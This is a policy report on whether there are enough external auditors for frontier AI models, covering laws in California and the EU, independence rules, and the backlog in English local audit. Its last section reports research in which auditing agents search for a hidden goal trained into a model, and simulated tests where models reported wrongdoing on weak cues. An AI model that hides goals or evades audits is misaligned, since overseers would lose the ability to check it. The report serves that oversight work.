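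OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The terms do include some protection, since OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If OpenAI won't formally confirm something that employees told Apollo, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which would at least show readers where the evidence is incomplete.

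Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff to explain what they are looking at. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One had been the main technical contact for the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, and evaluators would then need more time to find the same things out themselves.

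### Can general audit firms learn the technical work?

In the European Union, general audit firms have already taken on a new kind of technical audit. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation algorithms. The Act requires auditors to have proven expertise in risk management and technical competence, but sets no minimum team size or number of hours.

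The first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consulting firm FTI audited X. Holistic AI, a small company that specialises in assessing AI, audited Wikipedia.

Much of this work suits an accounting firm. An auditor can check whether a platform answers complaints, or tells users why it removed their posts, by tracing a sample of cases through its records. It is much harder to judge whether a platform has done enough to stop its recommendations from harming teenagers, because the Act doesn't define "enough". Accounting firms raised this problem in 2023, when the European Commission consulted them on the detailed rules. They doubted that they could give reasonable assurance without agreed benchmarks. In the first reports, auditors often relied on the platforms' own definitions of the Act's vaguer terms, and some gave no conclusion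 on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

Academics and campaign groups criticised the audits because they tested procedures more than effects. The criticism is fair, but it isn't clear that more engineers would have solved the problem, since an engineer can measure what an algorithm recommends without knowing how much harm the law allows.

General firms could therefore probably learn the governance part of a frontier AI audit quickly. But most of the work is testing the models, and an accountant can't become a machine-learning engineer in a few weeks. Accenture bought a company that already had such people. Other large firms can do the same, but this only moves existing specialists between employers unless the firms also train new ones.

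### Recruiting people who know the systems

The people best able to test a frontier model are often those who could build one, so auditors compete for staff with the companies they audit. Apollo's advertised salaries are high by most standards, but leading AI companies often offer researchers more than $300,000 plus shares. Evaluators can still attract people who care about safety or want to speak freely. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop the tests.

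Former employees know where the evidence is likely to be and which explanations to doubt. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many also own shares in their former employer that they can't yet sell. If an evaluator earning $200,000 a year held $2 million of such shares, a report that lowered the company's value by 5% would cost them $100,000, half a year's pay. US rules for financial auditors forbid members of the audit team from owning any shares in the client.

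Assigning people who own shares in one developer to audits of others only partly solves the conflict of interest, because somebody with shares in OpenAI might profit from a damaging report on Anthropic. An auditor could require them to sell first, but this may be impossible while the company remains private. Excluding them would be simple, but would remove some of the most knowledgeable people from an already small field. A compromise is to let them explain systems and design tests while colleagues without shares reach the conclusions, if the auditor has enough of those colleagues.

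Moving from an evaluator to a developer also creates a conflict, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to regulators who join firms they once oversaw. Personal ties attract suspicion even where no money changes hands. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff.

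### Who has named an auditor?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House statement that CNA summarises named no auditors.

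OpenAI has said its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the accord. Anthropic chose Accenture before the accord existed and also has METR researchers on site, but it hasn't clearly said whether either is its auditor under the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named an auditor by early December, though Google and Meta have worked with METR before.

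METR could not serve all six companies the way it serves Anthropic. That would take 36 researchers, six at each company, and METR lists only 25 technical staff.

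## What do AI laws and proposals demand of auditors?

None of the main AI laws adopted by December 2026 sets a minimum size for an auditor. Like the standards for financial audits, most require "sufficient" people or expertise and leave somebody to judge how much is enough. We can compare the laws by which of four things they require: a minimum size for the auditor, a certain number of staff or amount of time, a test of the auditor's competence, and a check on whether the market has enough auditors.

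### California's two laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a status meant to show expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from doing certain audits. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI.

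Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 gives developers some reason to do so, because a suitable audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues over harm from an AI model. Its text does not direct courts to consider how many people did the audit or how long they took.

The state's Government Operations Agency has to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists what the agency must at least consider:

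- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its metrics and methods
- whether it employs or "otherwise" engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise"
- how it manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is free from the control of the company it assesses

An IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

The word "sufficient" here applies to expertise, not headcount, so an organisation with one expert engineer might qualify. SB 813 allows a single person to be an AI auditor, so it doesn't imply a minimum size either.

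An applicant can also count contractors. This helps small organisations assemble rare combinations of skills, but contractors may have little time to spare. For example, if an applicant lists ten outside virologists and security testers, each available for five days a year, they could supply 50 days of work. That is about 5% of the 980 person-days in the low estimate for testing one major release.

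The list of criteria in SB 813 is only a starting point, and the agency may add a minimum number of staff or years of experience. Applicants must submit their qualifications, their proposed methods and whatever documents the agency needs to check them, so the agency could also ask how many hours each expert has free. The law requires the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable. For example, the agency could borrow the duty in ISQM 1 to give each team enough time, or the experience rule for medical-device reviewers.

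SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers should have a good idea of how long a proper test takes, but their employers would pay for the audits and might prefer a less demanding standard.

Once designated, an IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes to its governance, its funding and the information in its application. It doesn't have to publish how many audits it did or how many hours they took. It would have to report losing half of its engineers only if its application had covered them.

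The agency must also have a procedure for suspending IVOs. The grounds it must consider include false statements, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's competence. Taking on too much work isn't among them. An IVO that accepted ten audits with enough staff for two would probably break another rule eventually, but it might have signed several bad reports by then.

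### A register of names

AB 1405 sets much lower requirements for auditors' skills than SB 813 does. According to Mondaq, an auditor registers by giving its contact details, the laws under which it audits, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. It must also list any relevant certifications, but it doesn't appear to need any, so clients can't rely on the register to judge whether an auditor is competent.

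A register is still useful for enforcement. Madoff's auditor avoided checks for years by declaring that it did no audits, which would be harder if every audit report had to come from a registered firm. Auditors in California will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the law protects an auditor's employees from retaliation for whistleblowing. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

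Each audit report must also describe the audit's limitations. An auditor that had only four days with a model could disclose that there, and readers could judge how much to trust the conclusion. This requirement might help readers more than the registration does.

The duty to register covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An audit of whether OpenAI follows its framework would therefore probably count, but a biology test that OpenAI commissions for its own use might not. As a result, some organisations that test frontier models may never have to register.

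Lawmakers loosened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with auditees as the bill progressed. According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors would at first have had to wait 12 months after an audit before taking such a job. The final law bans them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one only during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

Auditors may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the auditee within the past 12 months. Someone who worked on image generation at a developer could audit its biology safeguards soon after leaving, as long as no other interest impaired their objectivity. Because the rule doesn't exclude all recent employees, it keeps more people with relevant knowledge available in a field that has few of them.

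Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements, whether or not they understand AI, because the state accountancy board already supervises them.

The emphasis on independence matches what the sponsors wanted. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

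Newsom shortened the timetable nine days after signing the laws. SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to write its criteria, and AB 1405 gave it until January 2029 to open the register. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved these deadlines to 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts on 1 January 2029. Until the agency publishes its criteria, nobody can know what "sufficient technical expertise" means in practice.

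### What lawmakers removed from SB 813

An early, more ambitious version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private organisations for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

IVOs would also have had to report every year on the "adequacy of existing evaluation resources". This requirement was the closest thing to a check on market capacity in any version of the bill. An IVO would know better than most whether good testers were hard to find, though it might not want to admit its own shortage. Lawmakers dropped the requirement before the final round of changes.

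The amendments of August 2026 then removed a planned state commission on AI standards and safety, which would have developed standards for how auditors assess AI systems. A California Assembly analysis of the earlier bill also refers to audits under an "advanced safety standard", which would have gone beyond checking compliance with state law. The Senate accepted the amendments on 30 August with no votes against.

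Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency chooses the IVOs and considers existing standards, but no new body writes detailed standards for the audits. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, which makes it harder to decide how many people an IVO needs. To assess a model's biological risks, one IVO might propose a week of automated tests and another three months of expert red-teaming. A staffing requirement that suited the second would be excessive for the first.

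California had also tried to give the market time to grow. A 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to have a yearly audit by an outside body, starting in 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis, the delay was meant to let the "nascent industry of AI auditors" expand to meet demand. Lawmakers then dropped the requirement to answer the bill's opponents, according to a later Assembly analysis. A fixed starting date is a crude way to allow for capacity, since nobody knew in 2025 how many auditors there would be in 2030. But potential auditors could see when customers would arrive, which gave them a reason to hire.

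### California's plans for compulsory audits

The executive order also required the agency to study tougher rules, including whether IVOs should work on site at large frontier developers, verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and keep checking that a "kill switch" could shut a model down. Each of these duties would give IVOs continuing work instead of an occasional audit.

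The agency's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is partly about making sure that audits are accurate and not "regulatory theater", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). California would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

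Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously. They would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would again decide what audits must cover, which would restore some of what the August amendments removed.

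A licence would also matter more than the present designation. Under SB 813, an auditor that loses its designation can still sell audits if it is on the register, whereas under the new plan an auditor that lost its licence would lose access to the compulsory work. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could revoke the licences of IVOs that lacked sufficient independence or technical expertise, though officials would still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

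The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose, mainly to keep auditors independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Assignment could also prevent overload. An official who assigns every audit can see that one IVO already has three and send the fourth to another, whereas a developer choosing its own auditor may not know how busy the IVO is. If the official also knew how many people each IVO had, assignment would achieve much of what a cap on audits per partner does, without a fixed number.

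Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. Auditors need computing power. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) compared SB 813 with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits. A 5% surcharge on a $10 million audit, for example, would raise $500,000, slightly more than that investigation used. A public cluster could run openly available models for auditors who don't want to depend on donated credits from the company they are auditing, but it couldn't run OpenAI's own models without OpenAI's help.

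None of this is binding yet. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### A federal bill and a voluntary promise

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a national licence for IVOs and require certain frontier developers to hire one. Congress has not passed it. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

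The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, to review every year whether there is enough capacity to carry out the assessments. Neither of California's laws requires anything similar. Such a review would be most useful if it counted people by skill as well as counting licensed organisations. Ten IVOs might have 300 staff between them but only two virologists who know how to test a language model, so developers would have to queue for biology tests even though the total number of staff seemed sufficient.

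A yearly review may also be too slow for this market. Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff during 2026, and an evaluator could be left without enough people for its next audit if one developer hired a handful of red-teamers. The review would still give Congress better figures than it has now, and a shortage that appeared two years in a row would be unlikely to be due to chance.

As reported, the White House Accord of September 2026 includes a promise by its signatories to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but sets no minimum size, experience or skill for the auditor. A company could apparently keep the promise by hiring METR, a large accounting firm or a two-person consultancy, for two weeks or a year.

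The signatories had about three months to find an auditor. Notified bodies for medical devices need 12 to 18 months to train a new assessor, so few auditors could have trained extra staff for this work in time. The signatories will mostly have to hire existing audit organisations or accept auditors who learn on the job.

### Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires a notified body to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff at all times. These staff must have experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system and of data and computing. The notified body may use subcontractors, but it must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work. It must also be independent of the provider it assesses and of that provider's competitors.

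The EU AI Act's wording resembles the rules for medical devices, but leaves out their minimum of four years' experience. The omission may be sensible, since few people had four years' experience of assessing modern AI when the Act became law in 2024. But without a minimum, each of the 27 national authorities could interpret "sufficient" differently.

These authorities check applicants before letting them start work, much as the FRC does with auditors of banks and listed companies in Britain. The Act requires the authorities themselves to have enough competent staff. The European Commission can investigate a notified body if it has reason to doubt the body's competence.

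Article 31 has little effect on frontier AI, however. Notified bodies assess some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, as well as AI in products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. General-purpose models don't need a notified body's approval.

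The rules for notified bodies took effect in August 2025, a year before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due, so that the bodies would be ready in time. But technical standards and national preparations ran late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

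The extra time should help notified bodies hire, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether they have. The Commission must regularly report on whether national authorities have enough money, equipment and people. It doesn't have to do the same for notified bodies, even though a shortage of them caused years of delay for medical devices.

### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Companies can show how they comply with the AI Act by signing the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties that the code covers since August 2026.

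The Code's chapter on safety and security requires the people who test a model to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. It suggests three ways to show this:

- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a published or widely used test for the risk
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience where the field is new

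This is the most specific competence test in any of these texts. A virologist with three years in a laboratory could meet it without having used a language model, so the team also needs someone who has used one. The Code requires a candidate to meet only one of the three, so it doesn't exclude people who are good at a job that hardly existed three years ago.

The Code also requires developers to give testing teams adequate time, access, computing power, staff and engineering support. Placing this duty on developers makes sense because they control most of these resources.

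Signatories must normally have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The external evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. Signatories can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find anyone qualified despite looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

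That second exception deals with a shortage of evaluators one model at a time. It keeps the shortage from blocking every release and avoids forcing developers to hire unqualified evaluators. But a developer that would rather not have outsiders look at its model has little reason to search hard. It could offer low pay or poor access, receive no suitable applications and report that nobody was available. To prevent this, the Commission would need to examine the terms offered as well as the number of applications.

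The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Next Web reported that Europe appointed 60 of them in June 2026. That is more than twice METR's 25 technical staff, but experts of this kind usually have other jobs, so they would provide far less than 60 people's full-time work.

### Certifiers of AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit a company's AI management system, meaning the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in general.

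The two standards together require a certifier to define what its people need to know about AI and to show that they know it. The audit team must be competent as a whole, so a technical expert can supply knowledge the lead auditor lacks. The certifier must also work out how much time each client's audit needs and record its reasons. Accreditation bodies check this by reading files and sitting in on some audits, where they can see whether an auditor follows up on a vague answer or simply accepts it.

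A certificate of this kind reveals little about a frontier model. The audit can show that a named manager must approve each release and that the company reviews its risks every quarter, but a certifier could establish both without testing the model. Anyone who mistakes the certificate for a safety audit would be relying on a team that may have had no reason to include a virologist or a red-teamer.

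### The answers side by side

The table covers adopted laws, commitments and standards. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but it would add a regular official review of market capacity, which none of the adopted measures includes.

| Text | Minimum size | Staff or time | Competence | Market capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | None | None | "Sufficient technical expertise", which the state has yet to define | No check |
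| AB 1405 (California) | None | None | No test; auditors list the certifications they have | No check |
| White House Accord | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | None | Enough staff permanently available | Experience and knowledge of the relevant AI systems | No check on notified bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Adequate time, staff and computing power | Expertise in the risk and in testing models | Exception if no qualified evaluator is available |
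| ISO/IEC 42006 | None | Certifier works out the time for each client | Knowledge of AI and of management systems | No check |

The laws and standards that include a competence test all define it mainly in words rather than numbers, so the result depends heavily on who applies it. Under Article 31, a public authority decides whether a notified body is competent before it starts work, and the same will apply to IVOs in California. Under the Code of Practice, the developer is the first to judge whether the evaluator it plans to hire is competent.

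### Accrediting auditors and inspecting them

Brundage and colleagues want a tiered accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, in which an organisation can qualify for simpler work before it is ready for the hardest audits. For example, a group of 15 might be accredited to lead audits at AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels, but need more staff, tighter security and a record of good work before leading one at AAL-2. A single pass mark would either be too low for the most demanding audits or exclude that group from the simpler ones.

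Accreditation would depend partly on credentialed staff, but no credential for testing frontier models yet has standing comparable to an accountant's licence. Someone would have to design one and keep revising it, because hard tests can become too easy within a year.

The same paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" to oversee AI auditors roughly as the PCAOB oversees accounting firms. California's new laws have no close equivalent. They provide for a check when an organisation applies to become an IVO and for investigations of alleged violations, but not for routine inspections of finished audits, so an IVO's careless work might go unnoticed for years if nobody complained.

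An oversight body could ask a second team to repeat some audits. If there are 24 major releases a year, as assumed earlier, repeating one audit in ten would take about nine full-time people, a small department, at the low estimate of work per release. At the high estimate, it would take about 86 people, almost as many as the low estimate requires for all 24 original audits.

Some evaluators have agreed on conditions for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators can cite its guideline of 20 business days when a developer offers them less time.

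The standard specifies 20 days but not a team size, so a team of two would provide 40 person-days and a team of ten would provide 200. Because the standard is voluntary, an evaluator that insists on 20 days may lose the work to one that accepts four.

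## Would a minimum standard improve audits or only reduce the number of auditors?

A minimum standard works by keeping some auditors out. It improves audits if most of those auditors would have done poor work and the remaining ones can take on their clients. Opponents doubt that either condition holds, and some don't think private firms should audit frontier AI at all.

### The case for a minimum

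In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how sellers of good products can lose sales when buyers can't judge quality. The same could happen to AI auditors. Suppose a thorough audit costs $5 million and would bring the developer $6 million of extra business if customers knew it was thorough. A superficial audit costs $1 million and would bring in $1.5 million if customers knew it was superficial. If customers can't tell the two apart and think half of all audits are thorough, any audit brings in about $3.75 million. No developer would pay $5 million for that, so the thorough auditors lose their clients. Once customers realise that only superficial audits are left, an audit brings in only $1.5 million.

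A minimum standard that excluded superficial auditors would stop them from competing with more thorough ones, even if it couldn't show which of the remaining auditors were better. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) expect similar competition among the organisations that train and certify AI auditors, which could win customers by making their courses cheaper and quicker. They want policymakers to set minimum training and credential requirements as a "floor" for competence.

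A model may harm people who never bought it or read its audit. Scholl notes that some business customers might prefer an undemanding auditor, because the developer could concentrate on new features and the customers would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. If only customers were at risk, publishing each auditor's staffing and letting them choose might be enough. The risk to everyone else is a better reason for a binding rule than the risk to customers.

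All of this assumes that the minimum measures something related to quality. In accounting, the smallest auditors do worse on average, but a superficial auditor with 50 employees would still pass a headcount test.

### Scarce auditors

Even a small shortage of auditors creates a growing backlog. If auditors can complete 20 major audits a year and developers need 24, the backlog is four audits after one year and eight after two. Clearing those eight would take all the auditors nearly five months, while new work kept arriving. Europe's medical-device makers faced a much worse shortage.

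The conservative newsletter Amuse on X raised this objection to the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. A company with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce auditor on retainer and wait for an answer, but a laboratory of 12 engineers may run out of money first. The bill would require only very large developers to retain an IVO, which protects the smallest laboratories. Mid-sized developers would still need yearly audits, probably by many of the same people. Established auditors would also benefit, because a minimum makes it harder for new auditors to compete.

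English local government shows how much harm a shortage of auditors can do. Councils, police authorities and similar bodies must publish audited accounts every year, and almost all once did so on time.

| Financial year | Deadline | Audits finished by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 30 September 2016 | 97% |
| 2019–20 | 30 November 2020 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | 30 September 2021 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 30 November 2022 | 12% |
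| 2022–23 | 30 September 2023 | 1% |
| 2023–24 | 28 February 2025 | 90% |
| 2024–25 | 27 February 2026 | 92% |

The first two percentages come from Local Government Lawyer's *Spending watchdog warns on backlog of audit opinions in local government*, and the next two from the National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023). The rest come from *May 2026 audit opinion data* (2026) by Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), which appoints auditors for most of these bodies. The number of overdue audits peaked at 918 in September 2023, according to the UK government's *Local audit reform* (2025).

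Several things went wrong at about the same time. On-time audits became less common after the government brought the deadline forward by two months in 2017–18, according to the UK government's *Measures to improve local audit delays*. From 2018–19 the bodies had to appoint private firms, directly or through PSAA. Regulators demanded more work on each audit, councils made more complicated investments, and council finance teams were short-staffed. The National Audit Office found that local audit was a relatively unattractive career. Experienced staff were already scarce before Covid made the delays worse.

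Higher fees did not quickly clear the audit backlog. Conrad (2023) reported in January that councils faced an average fee increase of 150%, and the backlog peaked eight months later. Higher fees can attract auditors, but training them takes years.

The government cleared most of the backlog by setting "backstop" dates. An auditor that hadn't finished by then generally had to issue a disclaimer, a statement that it had too little evidence to give an opinion. PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2026) shows that auditors eventually disclaimed 243 of 460 opinions for 2023–24 because of the backstop. For 2024–25 they had disclaimed 188 by the deadline, slightly more than the 183 clean opinions they issued. The 90% and 92% in the table are therefore much weaker results than they appear. EY audits many of these councils, and its *From reset to recovery* describes the backlog as cleared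 "at the cost of assurance".

*NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (Dunton, 2026) reported that missing or unaudited council figures had again prevented an opinion on the accounts of the whole UK public sector. A few bodies had no auditor at all. Warrington Borough Council had none appointed for 2023–24, according to the UK government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*.

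This market already has a staffing minimum. Only a "Key Audit Partner" may sign a local audit, and a firm needs at least two of them before it can do any. ICAEW, the accountancy body that registers local auditors, had only 11 firms and 107 such partners registered. Its *Overhauling the local audit system in England* (2025) says this requirement has played a significant part in the shortage and deters new firms. ICAEW argues that even auditors of banks don't face a similar extra requirement, although they have needed separate registration with the Financial Reporting Council since 2022.

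The number of partners may not be the main constraint. With about 460 bodies in PSAA's scheme, 107 partners would each sign four or five of these audits, plus their health service work. Some respondents to the government's consultation thought it was harder to keep newly qualified auditors than to find partners. They also worried that fewer people would choose to qualify for the difficult audits if ordinary audit partners could sign the simpler ones.

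The experience requirement may do more to keep firms out than the two-person minimum. A new firm can't easily give its own people experience of local audits before it is allowed to do them, so it has to recruit from firms already in the market. ICAEW wants to drop the fixed period of experience and judge each applicant's competence instead.

The government has accepted part of this argument and is moving the criteria for these partners from primary legislation to a new Local Audit Office, which can change them more easily. The office will also appoint auditors and oversee their quality, according to the UK government's *Local audit reform*. Under the UK government's *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025), it must try to ensure a suitable range of auditors "able and willing" to do the work, and it may audit councils itself. The government planned to set up the office in autumn 2026,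 and *MPs back Bill Butler as Local Audit Office chair* (Eichler, 2026) reported that it should be fully operational by spring 2027.

AI regulators could act before a shortage develops. Brundage and colleagues want reports at least every quarter on audit capacity and how fast it is growing. They suggest training academic researchers as auditors and letting unaccredited people do limited technical work under someone accredited. They also warn that small auditors may refuse the most dangerous systems for fear of lawsuits they couldn't afford, and propose carefully limited legal protection. Amuse on X wants published waiting times, and wants developers to be able to take valid evidence from one auditor to another so that they don't have to start again when they switch.

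Whether a minimum helps overall depends on how many audits it prevents. Suppose 24 releases each contain one serious problem, and existing auditors would find half of these, or 12. A strict minimum raises the discovery rate to 80%, but the remaining auditors can cover only 12 releases, so they find nine or ten problems. They would have to cover at least 15 releases to find 12 problems. If the law blocked unaudited releases, the 12 without an auditor would be delayed rather than released unchecked, and a government might accept that for the most dangerous models. England's experience suggests that the government might also come under pressure to accept unfinished audits.

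### Too few clients for an independent auditor

Capacity and independence can conflict. A bigger team costs more, so the fee rises, and the auditor has more to lose if the client leaves. British rules limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client to 15%, or 10% if the client is a listed company. An auditor whose clients all pay the same therefore needs at least seven clients, or ten if they are listed.

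Only six companies signed the White House Accord. An auditor that worked for all six and nobody else would get 16.7% of its income from each, so it would exceed both limits even though it had the entire market. If two auditors had three clients each, every client would provide a third of its auditor's income.

Other work can lower the percentage, but the auditor needs a lot of it. The table assumes that each frontier developer pays $10 million a year.

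| Frontier clients | Share from each with no other work | Other income needed for 15% | Other income needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $56.7 million | $90 million |
| 2 | 50% | $46.7 million | $80 million |
| 3 | 33.3% | $36.7 million | $70 million |
| 6 | 16.7% | $6.7 million | $40 million |

An auditor with three frontier clients would have to earn more from other work than from auditing frontier AI. The rule would therefore favour large consulting firms such as Accenture, which could do this easily, over specialised evaluators, which could not. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic creates a conflict of interest that the percentage doesn't capture. METR would pass with 0%, since it takes no fees from AI companies, although it needs their permission to see unreleased models.

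Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. A limit of 35% would allow an auditor to have three equal clients. But if a 45-person auditor lost one of them, it could lose the income that pays 15 of its staff, so it would be hard to call it independent. Brundage and colleagues also note that an auditor could work for companies outside frontier AI, as long as it keeps audits strictly separate from consulting. Testing a hospital's diagnostic software would probably raise fewer conflicts than advising an AI developer.

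The alternative is to stop the developer from paying the auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, by business customers in regulated industries, from a pool run by a regulator, or through an industry levy. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well these work. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they pay if something goes wrong. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they could be global and hit many policyholders at once.

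Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund under which no single developer could cut off an assessor's income. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors who work with only one company, but rotation needs several capable assessors to choose from. The fund would also require assessors to have a record of successful red-teaming, which a new organisation might struggle to acquire.

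An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports paying auditors from a central pool. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. The experiment imposed no rule about the size of audit firms, yet these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so payment alone may not have caused the improvement. Pollution readings are also much easier to repeat than judgements about whether an AI model is safe.

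### If AI does the work, why count people?

A minimum headcount may become outdated quickly if AI does much of the auditing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, so that they apply the same methods to every client and can keep checking between full audits. One early tool, stampr-AI, checks for signs that a developer has changed the model behind its public service. Auditors don't have to watch for such changes themselves, but someone must still find out whether a change matters.

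AI can also investigate models. In July 2025 Anthropic described an AI agent that looked for a hidden goal the company had trained into a model. The agent found the goal in 13% of single investigations. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. In an earlier exercise with the same kind of model, three of four human teams found the goal within three days. The team that failed had less access to the model and its training data than the others, so access mattered as well as skill.

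Anthropic released another tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an AI auditor simulates it for the model under test, including the users and the results of any software the model tries to use. A second AI scores the conversations so people can read the worst ones first. Anthropic tried 111 such situations on 14 models. Some models reported wrongdoing even when the alleged offence was harmless, which suggests they were partly following the cues of a familiar story. A person has to notice this before treating the scores as evidence of how a model would behave in a real company.

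AI models in December 2026 are far more capable than the ones behind these results, so the 2025 success rates probably understate what such tools can do now. But METR couldn't fully trust the AI models that read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

Checking such readers properly still takes a lot of human time. If people reread 59 transcripts chosen at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the AI had misread fewer than 5% of them. Rereading them at 50 hours each would take one person about 20 months. Checking only the passages the AI quotes is much quicker and would catch false alarms, but it wouldn't reveal what the AI had missed.

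A second AI from a different developer could repeat the reading with little extra staff time. This would help most if the two systems made different mistakes, but they might have been trained on similar data and miss the same problems. An auditor that uses a client's own model to examine that client has a more obvious problem.

A regulator could test an auditor's people and software together by giving the auditor models with faults the regulator has planted. This would measure the chance of finding a problem more directly than headcount does. The test would need many faults, because an auditor that found 16 of 20 (80%) could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those developers create by accident, and the regulator would have to keep inventing new faults.

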